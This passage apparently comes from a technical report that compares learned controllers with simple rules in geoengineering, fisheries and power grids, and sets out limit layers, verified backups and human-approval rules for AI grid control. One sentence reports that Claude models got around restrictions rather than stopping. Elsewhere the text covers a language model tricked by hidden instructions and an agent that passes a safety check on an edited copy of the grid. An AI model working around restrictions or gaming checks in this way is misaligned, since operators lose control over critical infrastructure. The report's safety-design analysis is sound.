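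The schedule is optimal for a badly chosen score. The fault is easy to see here because the solution is a single exponential curve. A network trained on the same score would probably learn a similar delay, but its designers would have to run simulations and plot the results to find it.

### Learned policies for SAI

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed training a network to plan SAI. Each year, their agent would choose one of ten injection levels in each of 73 latitude bands, which gives 10⁷³ possible actions. Their climate model takes about 15 hours to simulate a year on one processor thread, so they planned to train the agent on an emulator and check the result in the full model. The reward would depend on the worst-affected place on Earth:

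reward = −max over all places of [a × |rainfall change| + b × |temperature change|]

The weights a and b set how much each kind of change matters. This worst-case rule applies to places instead of probabilities, and it would stop an agent from sacrificing one region to improve the average. The rule would also be noisy, because some place has freak weather every year. The proposed training episodes lasted only ten years, the same length as the simulations that misled Kravitz and colleagues about the Southern Ocean. The paper was a proposal and contained no trained policy.

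*Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, published in December 2025, describes a working controller. Quan, Koll and colleagues first tested their algorithm on 21 versions of a simple energy-balance model for which they could calculate the best aerosol pattern exactly, and it found that pattern. They then moved to a three-dimensional climate model. Carbon dioxide doubles at the start of each 30-year episode, which would warm the planet by 2.67 °C without intervention. Every month the agent sets the amount of aerosol in seven latitude bands, based on five-year averages of the changes in temperature and in rainfall minus evaporation.

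The monthly reward combines the two kinds of error:

reward = −√(temperature error² + water error²)

Each error is measured as a fraction of its size in the warm climate without SAI. If both errors stayed at full size, the score would be −1.41 a month, or about −509 over an episode. The agent scored −400 before training and −99 after 34 episodes, and further training did not improve its score. The best strategy with aerosol constant in space and time scored −124, so the learned policy's total error was about a fifth lower. It achieved this partly by putting more aerosol over the inner tropics and the high latitudes.

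In a second task, SAI began only after warming passed 2.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, about five years after the doubling. The agent learned to start with almost 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ kg of aerosol per square metre and cut that to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ within ten years. It learned much the same schedule when the goal was only to cool the tropics.

The one-box model explains the large early dose. Five years after a doubling of carbon dioxide, the box is 1.6 °C too warm. A steady 3.7 W m⁻² of cooling would eventually remove the excess, but 0.8 °C would remain after another five years. A dose 50% larger would remove the whole excess in that time, and the controller could then return to 3.7 W m⁻². Quan and colleagues warn that people who start late, perhaps in an emergency, have a reason to inject heavily before they have tested the technology at a smaller scale.

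A proportional controller would also inject heavily at first. With a gain of 2.4 and an error of 1.6 °C, its initial output would be 3.7 + 2.4 × 1.6, or 7.5 W m⁻², about twice the steady amount. The network's early dose is useful evidence that it learned some physics, but it does not show that planners need a network.

### Limits of the SAI experiment

Quan and colleagues did not compare their policy with a linear controller such as the one from 2017. Their baseline, a constant layer, is weak because it can't respond to anything. The agent trained on the same sudden doubling in every episode and faced it again in the final evaluation, so the scores are little evidence of how it would handle a different path of emissions.

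The climate model is simple too. Its ocean is a single layer that stores heat, without the deep circulation that made ten-year runs misleading in the earlier work. Its aerosol does not drift or grow, and the agent sets the concentration directly. A real programme could only choose how much aerosol to inject and where, then wait for winds to spread it.

Another weakness is that the reward averages conditions around each circle of latitude before measuring the error, so a drought in one country could cancel out extra rain in another at the same latitude. The reward proposed in 2019 would have counted that drought in full. Quan and colleagues scored the agent on five-year averages so that it would not gain by damping the climate's natural ups and downs, but in the first task the trained agent still damped them slightly.

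The network also receives only an average of the past five years, with no running total of earlier errors, so it works more like a proportional controller than an integral one. If the aerosol were 30% weaker than in training, the network would probably leave part of the error permanently uncorrected. Researchers could test this by weakening the simulated aerosol without retraining the network. If the network failed, they could add the running total as an input.

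Quan and colleagues think RL is most promising for problems with many interacting targets, and write that no linear algorithm has yet controlled more than three climate objectives at once. That is a reasonable argument for more research, but the experiment did not test RL on such problems, because the agent had only two kinds of error to reduce. Training in a state-of-the-art model would take roughly 3,000 simulated years, or about two months on 2,000 processors. A large research centre could run that, so the computing time alone does not rule out a fair comparison.

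### Harvest control rules

Fishery managers face a similar choice between a short formula and a neural network, but they have much more real experience to draw on. Under a constant-rate rule, crews catch the same share of the stock every year. Under a constant-escapement rule, they leave a fixed amount of fish in the water and catch everything above it. This second rule often gives the best long-run catch in simple models, but it may close the fishery for years at a time.

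Canada's standard precautionary rule is a compromise. Let B be the surveyed weight of the stock. U\* is the best constant fishing rate, and B\* is the average stock under that rate. The permitted rate is

- zero if B is below 0.4B\*
- U\* × (B − 0.4B\*) ÷ 0.4B\* if B is between 0.4B\* and 0.8B\*
- U\* if B is above 0.8B\*

At 0.6B\*, for example, the rate is half of U\*, and the catch is about 30% of what it would be at B\*. The ICES rule also reduces the rate linearly, but the rate reaches zero only when no fish are left.

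All these rules depend only on the total weight of the stock. But a thousand young fish can weigh as much as a hundred old ones, and a manager might want to treat the two cases differently. A network can use both the total weight and the average size of the fish without anyone deciding in advance how to combine them.

### Walleye in Alberta

Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, tested whether that extra information helps. They simulated walleye, a freshwater sport fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada, dividing the stock into 20 age groups. The number of young fish varies moderately in most years, but each year has a 2.5% chance of a surge 10 to 30 times the normal size. The survey that estimates the stock has a typical error of 10%.

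They compared four kinds of rule: a constant rate, the standard precautionary rule, a version of that rule with all three of its numbers tuned by computer, and a neural network. One version of the network received only the weight of the stock, and the other also received the average weight of a fish. Of the three objectives, the first was total catch. The second raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, which rewards steady catches over occasional large ones. The third counted only fish more than ten years old, which anglers might value as trophies.

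The table gives average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each. Scores in different columns are not comparable.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, stock weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, stock and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

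For the first two objectives, a formula with three tuned numbers did as well as either network. Knowing the average weight did not help, though Montealegre-Mora and colleagues had expected it to help with every objective. For steady catches, it made results slightly worse because the network reacted to errors in the measured weight.

For trophy fish, the network with both measurements scored 32% more than the best other rule. After a surge of young fish, it waits until they are old enough to count toward the score, then takes a large share of the stock in a short burst. In one simulation it took about 75% of the stock in a year. A manager who knows only the stock's total weight can't tell when to do this.

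That lead may be somewhat too large, because the simpler rules were imperfectly tuned. A precautionary rule becomes a constant rate when both its thresholds are near zero, so a well-tuned one should never do worse than the best constant rate. The precautionary rule scored 89 and the constant rate 96, so the search had missed better settings. Even with better tuning, a rule that ignores the age of the fish seems unlikely to make up a gap of 30 points.

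In the table, the standard precautionary rule has about 10% less total catch than the tuned version, but none of the objectives rewarded its safety. In the simulated lake, each spawning fish has more surviving young when there are fewer spawners, so the stock recovers whenever fishing stops. The simulation therefore doesn't include the kind of permanent collapse the rule is meant to prevent.

The tuned rule also allows much heavier fishing. When tuned to maximise total catch, it allows fishing to start at 0.42 kg of fish per hectare and raises the catch to 63% of the stock at 2.13 kg. The standard rule never exceeds 13%. Suppose a survey reports 2 kg per hectare when the true stock is 1 kg, a twofold error that could have happened with northern cod. The tuned rule would take 58% of the fish instead of 21%, and the standard rule would take 13% instead of 5%. A 10% survey error is too small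 to expose this weakness, so a manager should repeat the tuning with much larger errors before adopting the result.

### Several species at once

The same group had earlier studied a more general question, whether managers do better with the exact best policy for a simple model or an approximate policy for a more realistic one. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in four simulated fisheries.

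With one species, the network learned something close to constant escapement, which is probably the best policy there. With three species and only one of them fished, the network and the fixed rules did about equally well. The network did better than the fixed rules when crews fished two competing species that a third one eats, and it still did better when one species' reproduction gradually slowed, a crude stand-in for climate change.

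In most of the simulations that ended early, the predator had almost died out because crews had taken too much of its prey. The network did better because it reduced fishing on both prey species when the predator became scarce. The fixed rules could not do this because each used data only on the species it controlled. A lower constant fishing rate also protected the predator, but it substantially reduced the catch.

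These results show that an approximate policy can beat an exact one when the simple model leaves out something important. They are weaker evidence for networks themselves, because nobody tested a fixed rule with one extra number that reduces fishing when the predator is scarce. The network also received perfect counts of all three species, which no real manager has.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues varied their parameters at random to check that the result did not depend on their choice, but they retrained the network and retuned the escapement rule for every new set. Their check shows that the training method works in many simulated fisheries. A real manager needs evidence that a network trained in one fishery would work in another, which this check does not provide.

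More worryingly, the single-species network fished hard at some very low stock levels. Early in training, when the stock was about to collapse anyway, the agent scored more by catching the last fish. Near-collapses then became too rare for it to unlearn the habit. Average scores would hardly reveal this fault, because a good policy almost never lets the stock fall that low. A real stock could get there after a few bad years, and the network would then do the opposite of what the manager wanted. Starting some training episodes from a depleted stock should help.

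The penalty for near-extinction may also have been too weak. It was 100 divided by the year in which the stock collapsed, so it fell from 10 points in year 10 to only about half a point in year 190, although a late collapse would be just as permanent.

### When a network is worth using

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not guarantee a good policy even in an easy problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a test on a fishery with one stock and a simple growth curve, where dynamic programming can find the best policy. Q-learning, a basic form of RL, remained far from that policy. Designers should therefore use exact methods where they can and check learning algorithms on problems with known answers, as Quan and colleagues did.

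A controller can also allow for an uncertain model without using a network. *Optimal harvesting policy for biological resources with uncertain heterogeneity* (Yoshioka, 2023) applied robust control to ayu, a river fish important to Japanese anglers. Managers of this fishery do not know exactly how growth varies from fish to fish. The method gives them a harvest plan and the pessimistic growth curve that the plan guards against. A biologist can judge whether fish could plausibly grow that slowly, which is much easier than judging whether a network is sound.

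Using an opaque learned policy is justified only when it clearly beats the best simple rule people can find, tuned just as carefully. The policy should also keep most of its lead when tested in a second model without retraining. Among the cases here, trophy walleye and the three-species fishery come closest to meeting this standard, but neither has passed the second test. Nobody has yet published results of the first test for SAI.

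Even a network that outperforms simpler rules may be most useful as a source of ideas. The walleye network suggests keeping the fishery closed until the average fish reaches a set weight, then fishing at a fixed high rate until the average falls to a second set weight. Researchers could tune the two weights and the fishing rate, then run the rule through the same 500 simulations. If it scored 120, it would capture about three-quarters of the network's lead over a constant rate, and managers could explain it to anglers in a sentence.

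Researchers can find such rules by plotting the network's action against one input at a time while holding the others at typical values. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues did this with the three-species network and found that its policy resembled constant escapement, with a threshold that changed with the other stocks. The plots should also cover extreme values so that researchers can notice heavy fishing on a nearly empty lake.

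The same approach could improve the linear SAI controller. If networks trained in several climate models all put extra aerosol at high latitudes, engineers could add an injection site there and retune the formula. They would still be able to calculate how the controller responds if the particles cool less than expected or the delay is long, and governments could debate its targets one by one. These advantages are worth a slightly worse score in simulation, because the decision affects everyone and nobody can rehearse it.

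## Setting hard limits on AI in grid control

People have months to examine each decision of a controller for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), but a grid controller may act every few minutes or faster. If it acts without human approval, engineers have to decide beforehand what it may do. They then put a simpler program, called a limit layer, between the AI and the equipment to check each command and pass it on, change it or block it.

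### The N-1 rule

The basic limit on a transmission grid is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one element, such as a line, transformer or power station. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, supply a city. Together they could carry 200 MW, but if one tripped, the other would have to carry all 200 MW and would soon trip too, so the rule limits the pair to a total of 100 MW. If an AI system proposes 120 MW because distant power is cheaper, the limit layer returns 100 MW.

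The city still needs the other 20 MW, so the layer needs another source for it, such as a generator on the city's side of the lines. Without one, the layer would avoid a possible overload but make a shortage certain.

On a real grid, the power from a tripped line spreads over many routes. Engineers estimate the effect with

flow on A after B trips = flow on A + k × flow on B

where k is the share of line B's power that moves to line A. If A carries 70 MW, B carries 60 and k is 0.4, A would carry 94 MW after the trip, which is within a rating of 100. Now suppose the AI opens a third line and k rises to 0.6. Even if A and B carry the same as before, A would reach 106 MW after the trip. A fixed table of limits is therefore not enough, and the layer has to recalculate them for every switching action the AI proposes.

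Some operators relax the rule when they can correct an overload quickly. If each line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, the pair could carry 120 MW in total, as long as something reliably reduces the flow to 100 MW within 15 minutes of one line tripping. This 20% gain from the same lines is one of the better reasons to want fast AI control. But the remaining line is then safe only if the correction works, so a learned program should not be the only system that can make it.

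The N-1 criterion covers the loss of one component at a time. A grid with 100 lines has 100 single line losses to check, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Beyond single losses, operators usually check only the combinations they have a reason to fear, such as the loss of two circuits on the same towers.

### Limits that hold on average

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the training:

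maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total violations] ≤ d

The usual method subtracts μ × violations from the reward. It raises μ while the program breaks the limit more often than d allows, and lowers μ when it doesn't. This would have helped with the flaw in the Jiangsu scoring, where the fixed penalty for a slight voltage violation lowered the score less than higher losses did, because μ would have kept rising until violations were rare enough.

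The result holds only on average. If d allows violations in 0.1% of five-minute steps, the program may break the limit about 105 times a year. The constraint counts those violations the same whether they are scattered across the year or all fall within one nine-hour storm. A constraint on CVaR would give the storm more weight. Either way, the average is taken over simulated conditions, and the result holds only if training has found a policy that meets the constraint. Constrained training is a good way to get a program that seldom needs correcting, but it does not impose a hard limit.

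### Limits that hold at every step

A shield checks each action before the equipment carries it out. It uses a model to predict the next state and allows the action only if that state is within limits and leaves at least one safe action for the following step. For example, emptying a battery to relieve a line breaks no limit now, but it may leave the operator without a safe action five minutes later.

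Control barrier functions apply the same idea to quantities that vary continuously. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the pair of lines, h can be 100 minus the total flow. The layer then requires

next h ≥ (1 − α) × present h

and picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI proposed. When α is 1, the rule only forbids crossing the limit, so a proposal of 120 comes back as 100. A smaller α also slows the approach. If the flow is 90 MW and α is 0.2, the flow may rise to 92, then 93.6, then 94.9. It gets ever closer to 100 but never passes it.

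That guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the flow is always 3 MW higher than predicted, perhaps because the model leaves out some rooftop solar panels. Starting from 90 MW, h falls from 10 to 5, then to 1, then to −2.2. The flow passes the limit on the third step, even though the layer approved every command. Requiring an extra 3 MW of predicted room at each step keeps the flow within the limit, as long as the error never exceeds 3 MW. The drawback is that the layer never allows a predicted flow above 97 MW.

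Sometimes no permitted command exists. For example, if a power station trips and the flow jumps to 110 MW, the layer has no safe command to choose until other equipment brings the flow down.

### A verified backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a design called Simplex for controllers that nobody can fully verify. The complex controller, in this case the AI, runs the system while a simple one that engineers have verified stands by. A monitor hands control to the simple one before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. The guarantee depends on the monitor, the measurements and the calculation of that region, not on how good the AI is.

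The monitor often has to hand control to the backup well before the flow reaches the limit, because the backup takes time to work. Suppose the flow on the pair of lines is rising by 5 MW a minute and the backup needs four minutes to start a generator that stops the rise. To keep the flow within 100 MW, the monitor must hand over by 80 MW. If it waits until 95 MW, the flow will reach 115 MW before the backup stops the rise. A faster backup, such as a battery, would let the AI use more of the lines' capacity.

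CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for operational technology, the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. Cyber security agencies in seven countries issued the guidance jointly, led by the American and Australian agencies. It recommends that operators set thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control, and that they make sure every AI-enabled process can fall back to traditional automation or manual operation.

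Recognising when to switch to a fallback is harder than providing one. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe a car-industry standard that requires designers to define the conditions a system was built for, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. They surveyed power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, and in all four found no domain-specific guarantees that hold in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, and little combined use of formal verification and live monitoring.

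The AI can also move the grid into a state the backup can't handle. For example, if engineers verified the backup for a substation's normal layout and the AI then splits the substation in two, the proof no longer applies. The shield should therefore reject any command that would take the grid outside the states the backup was verified for, even if the command breaks no ordinary limit.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
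|---|---|---|
| Constrained RL | Few violations on average | Training that succeeded, and real conditions like the simulated ones |
| Shield or control barrier function | No violation at any step | A correct model, or a known maximum error, and a permitted action to choose |
| Verified backup | Recovery after the AI goes wrong | Early handover, sound measurements and a grid the backup was verified for |

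A designer can use all three together. Constrained training makes interventions rare, the shield stops most of the remaining errors, and the backup handles cases where the shield has no permitted action.

### Results from simulated competitions

The best-known tests of learned grid control are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. An agent runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and change the output of power stations. The run ends early if the grid blacks out. The 2020 edition drew more than 300 participants and had two tracks, one in which an adversary disconnected lines without warning and another in which the mix of power stations changed.

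A team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, won both tracks with a method that Bo Zhou and colleagues described in 2021. A trained policy produced a short list of actions. The program then tested each one in the simulator and carried out only an action that respected the constraints, so the check worked much like a shield.

Adding the N-1 rule also helped. In 2023 Malte Lehna and colleagues modified another agent from the 2020 competition so that it preferred layouts that would stay stable after the loss of a line, and returned the grid to its original layout when it could. These changes improved the rule-based version's score by 27% on the competition's test sets. The learned version needed less computing time but, as with the walleye harvest rules, it performed only about as well as the improved rule-based version.

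The winner of the 2022 competition had a clearer advantage. Matthias Dorfer and colleagues adapted AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for chess and Go, to search for better grid layouts. They reported that their system cut average redispatch by 60%. Redispatch means paying some power stations to produce more and others less to relieve an overloaded line, so the system would save a lot of money on a real grid if it achieved the same cut there.

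The competition results may not carry over fully to real grids, because the competitions make a shield look better than it is. The agent tests its actions in the same simulator that then runs the grid, so the only surprises are forecast errors and disconnected lines. A real controller would also face errors in the model itself. For example, the simulator calculates a steady state for each step, so it can't reproduce a voltage cascade that takes a few seconds, and a shield built on it would approve actions that lead to one. The results are good evidence that searching and checking works better than acting on a neural network's first choice, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often a deployed controller would fail.

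### Language models that call a solver

Pacific Northwest's staff proposed a tool chain in which agents call a power-flow program, one of several such designs. The language model interprets the request and chooses the steps, and the power-flow program, or solver, calculates the numbers.

Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes another system. One of its agents schedules power stations, while another uses a weather forecast to simulate a hurricane and looks for equipment that might fail and outages that might spread. All figures and recommendations come from established tools, and the system verifies them before showing them to the operator, who makes the decisions. Argonne's researchers tried GridMind on standard test grids with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and reported consistently correct results, but the laboratory's account gives no error rates.

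RTE's version is more specific about how to keep an agent under control. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, present pypowsybl-mcp, which opens RTE's simulation software to language models. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. A study goes as follows:

1. The user asks a question in ordinary language.
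2. A planning agent turns it into steps, and the user approves or corrects the plan.
3. Another agent loads the grid, runs the simulations and collects the results.
4. The user reviews the results and decides whether to start another round.

The agent can use 34 tools in seven groups. One tool exports the study as an ordinary program, so an engineer can rerun it without the language model. Picault and Goubet also want the available tools to depend on the user's role, so someone in grid operation could not use the planners' tools for changing the network's structure. In preliminary tests, the agent completed N-1 studies on standard grids and on RTE's full-size grids. RTE has not yet measured how often the agent gets them wrong.

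Pacific Northwest's staff reported two faults: invented data categories and ignored instructions. A solver will usually catch the first kind, stopping with an error if an agent refers to a line that does not exist. But if the agent leaves out a planned outage it was told to include, the solver runs normally and returns a correct answer for a grid without the outage.

### What a solver check misses

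Stale data is the simplest case. Suppose one of the two parallel lines in the earlier example tripped four minutes ago, but the solver's data still show both in service. The solver approves a flow of 100 MW. The remaining line now carries the whole flow, and if it trips, the city loses all 100 MW. Because there is no other route into the city, the true N-1 limit is zero. A limit layer should therefore reject any check based on readings older than a fixed age, and repeat the check just before the command goes out.

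The agent may also study too few outages. Picault and Goubet show a plan for a request to perform "a N-1 contingency analysis" of disconnecting line 171 on a standard test grid with 186 lines and transformers. A correct answer about line 171 gives no assurance about the other 185, but a hurried reader could take the summary to mean that the grid is N-1 secure. The limit layer should test its own complete list of outages, regardless of which ones the agent studied.

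Sixteen of the pypowsybl-mcp tools inspect, change or manage the network model, which is necessary for planning studies. In a control room, however, an agent could edit a copy of the grid, pass the check with that copy and then recommend the action for the real grid. This could happen without any deception if the agent lost track of which version it was using. The final check should load the grid from the operator's own data through a connection the agent can't write to.

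The server also filters large results to fit in the language model's working memory. It leaves out limit violations that it classes as non-binding, though the agent can retrieve the details. This filtering is reasonable in a study, but the limit layer should use the unfiltered results.

A solver check has a deeper weakness as well: it assumes that the equipment on the grid behaves as its owners have declared.

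### How local protection brought down the Iberian grid

That assumption failed in Spain on 28 April 2025, when automatic devices, each protecting one piece of equipment, together helped to bring down the whole grid. The European investigation did not find AI among the causes of the blackout.

The problem was reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. In an invented example, a solar farm that absorbs 60 units at 300 MW would absorb only 40 at 200 MW, and none once it disconnected. Every plant that disconnected therefore raised the voltage for the plants still running.

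In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of oscillation, partly by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, which unintentionally raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some of the shunt reactors, which could have lowered the voltage, were off because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Small wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

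A transformer in Granada then tripped on overvoltage, causing the loss of 355 MW. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems, summarising the investigators' earlier factual report, put the 400 kV grid at 417.9 kV at that moment. The normal European range is 380 to 420 kV, but the protection had acted on the voltage at the transformer's other side.

Many relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a reading passes a threshold, had the wrong settings. Digital Substation, another trade publication, reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. Some thresholds were too low, and some relays acted instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A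 correctly set relay could therefore protect its own plant and still make the cascade worse by disconnecting it.

An ordinary N-1 check can miss this kind of failure. In an invented example, four plants disconnect at 418, 422, 425 and 428 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 4 kV. The voltage is 419 kV. An N-1 study models the loss of the first plant with the others still connected, which gives 423 kV, well below the limit of 435 kV. But 423 kV trips the second plant, which raises the voltage to 427 kV and trips the third. The voltage then rises to 431 kV and trips the fourth, which leaves the grid at the 435 kV limit with all four plants disconnected.

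The Iberian grid had passed its N-1 calculations that morning. *The SO presents its report* (2025), a statement from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, says that events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" and that the operator's daily calculations always assumed every plant would obey the rules. It blames plants that disconnected wrongly or failed to absorb enough reactive power. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in that explanation. The European panel agreed that plants had fallen short, but it also listed Spain's wide voltage range and the manual switching of reactors as causes.

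Red Eléctrica also says the reactors worked correctly and could not replace the dynamic control that power plants were required to provide. The panel still recommends automating them. This seems right, because the panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and automatic reactors would supply some of that margin quickly. More inertia, which many people proposed after the blackout, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Automating the reactors doesn't require AI, since a simple rule can switch them when the voltage passes a threshold.

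The blackout suggests that the simulator in an AI controller's limit layer should use the plants' real trip settings, follow each chain of trips to its end, and check voltage after every action, whatever the action was for. An AI system rewarded only for damping oscillations could easily have caused the same side effect as the operators did.

Limit layers can also combine to cause a collapse. Suppose 1,000 grid batteries each have their own AI controller and a shield that disconnects the battery at 430 kV. Each shield would act correctly for its own battery, but all 1,000 batteries would disconnect at once, possibly while they were holding the voltage down. Because disconnecting affects the grid, engineers should test the fallbacks together, stagger their thresholds and, where the equipment can stand it, have the batteries stay connected and keep absorbing reactive power.

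### Limits that an attacker can't move

All these mechanisms also depend on nobody tampering with them. On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The software behind these attacks quickly modifies requests that fail and uses passwords it finds. An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), named energy among the sectors that attackers had targeted with one such tool, ARTEX. Some of those intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

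Neither warning reports that anyone took control of grid equipment, and the FBI did not name the affected agencies or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). But three hours is much less time than a utility normally takes to investigate an alarm and install a fix, so the design has to limit the damage before anyone responds.

In voluntary joint guidance, CISA and its partners say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI, with no standing connection back in. They also ask operators to log the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines, and to insist that they can switch off AI features in equipment they buy.

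One-way data flow suits an advisory tool such as GridMind, but a controller has to send commands back. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the AI outside the control network and the limit layer inside it, connected by a channel that accepts only a plant name, a number and a time. If someone tricked the language model with a hidden instruction, it could send a bad number, but it could not send a program or change a setting.

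CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit active AI control without a person involved. Where an AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. This is sensible advice for dispatch, where operators have minutes to decide. A person can't step in during a fault that lasts a few seconds, so conventional protection should still be able to override the AI then.

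An attacker who controls the AI may still do harm with permitted commands. Moving the flow on the pair of lines between 60 and 100 MW every few seconds stays within the N-1 limit, but it could wear out equipment or set off an oscillation. The layer therefore needs to limit how fast and how often a setting may change, as well as its value. An attacker who controls a meter can do more harm, because if the meter reads 20 MW too low, the layer will allow a true flow of 120 MW as if it were 100. Comparing the reading with independent meters makes this attack harder, because the attacker would have to falsify several readings consistently.

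The limits need the most protection. If an engineer can raise them remotely with a password, so can anyone who steals the password, and the attacks the FBI describes are designed to find and reuse passwords. Requiring a physical key at the substation or control centre would slow legitimate changes, but that matters little because the limits should seldom change.

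## Deciding what humans must approve

An AI system can still take many actions within its hard limits, and a person should approve some of them first. Designers can sort these actions by asking whether a person has time to judge each one, and whether people can undo it within a time and at a cost that those affected would accept.

| | People can undo it | People can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to judge | The AI may act within limits while staff check a sample, as when it reschedules a battery for tomorrow | A named person or body approves each action, such as an annual catch quota |
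| There is no time to judge | The AI acts within limits and staff review it afterwards, as when it adjusts a plant's voltage setting | People approve a rule in advance, such as when to cut off customers to stop a frequency collapse |

A person has time to judge only if they can notice the problem, study it, choose a response and carry it out while the response is still useful. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes. An operator needs one minute to notice, seven to study the options and four to get the switching done, which leaves three. If a storm overloads two lines at once, the operator has to study them one after the other, and the second response comes four minutes too late. The same action therefore belongs in a different row when the control room is busy.

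A forecast doesn't always leave a person enough time to decide. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) gives the example of an operator who sees at 7:00 that an incident could happen in one area around 8:30. Only one preventive action is available, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take it. For a second possible incident, around 9:00 in another area, the operator has three corrective actions to compare. An assistant that flagged the first problem half an hour earlier would give the operator a real choice, which may help more than a better recommendation at 7:00.

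Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. Keeping the last setting is fine for most reversible actions. If waiting would do permanent damage, the system should start a fallback that people approved beforehand, not carry out the AI's own proposal.

The AI may also fail to wait for an answer. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. The limit layer, not the AI, should therefore hold back any command that lacks a required approval.

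### Fast and irreversible actions

Grids already have a standard way to handle actions that are fast and irreversible. When frequency falls below a threshold, relays cut off a fixed block of customers. Engineers choose the threshold and the block long before, and nobody approves the individual cut. Fisheries have a slower version. Iceland closes fishing grounds at short notice when inspectors find too many undersized fish in the catch, because killing those fish can't be undone.

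An approval of this kind should state the trigger, the largest action the rule allows, which customers are exempt and when the approval expires. It should also list the failures the rule is not meant for. One is high voltage, as in the Iberian blackout, because cutting off customers tends to push the voltage higher. Approvers who had seen that case in a simulation might have added a condition on voltage.

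They also have to accept some false alarms. If a cut does 1% as much harm as the blackout it would prevent, it is worth making whenever the chance of a blackout is above 1%. Under a good rule, nine out of ten cuts could therefore turn out to be unnecessary. The public should hear this before the first false alarm, because afterwards it will sound like an excuse.

People can approve a rule in this sense only if they can read it, which rules out most neural networks. As with harvest rules, designers can still use AI to search for better thresholds in simulation, then have a simple program apply the thresholds people accept.

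### GridOptions and the Dutch control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses an AI tool called GridOptions for decisions that allow time to think. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the first decision support tool of its kind in real control rooms, where operators use it to plan for the next day's congestion. Congestion means the flow on a line or transformer is near or above its limit. Operators can often relieve it cheaply by rerouting power, which they do by changing how lines connect inside substations.

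GridOptions looks for sequences of such changes and scores them on several objectives, including the flows with everything in service, the flows after the loss of any one element, and how much switching the plan needs. Few plans are best on every objective, so the tool offers several. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that it gives evidence for and against each option instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool, but give no measurements.

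Koster's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, examined how operators work with such tools. Koster observed eight operators in a TenneT control room over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. GridOptions, then at an early stage, presented plans, but operators had no practical way to ask for a variation or test their own ideas. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours, so they were often out of date.

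One incident shows what approval involves. An operator saw the load on one branch of the network rise to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. At 120%, the alarms went off. The operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither worked. Paying power stations to change their output would have taken too long, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left the system unable to survive the loss of another element. The operator then made two requests to producers, which permanently resolved a surplus of 50 MW. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared zero output but was producing 70 MW.

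GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software, so it would probably have missed this overload too. Comparing several of its plans would not have helped, because they would all have contained the same mistake. The operator found the mistake by comparing the forecast with live measurements, and a person who approves AI plans needs the same access to raw data.

Koster then designed ways for the operator and the tool to plan together:

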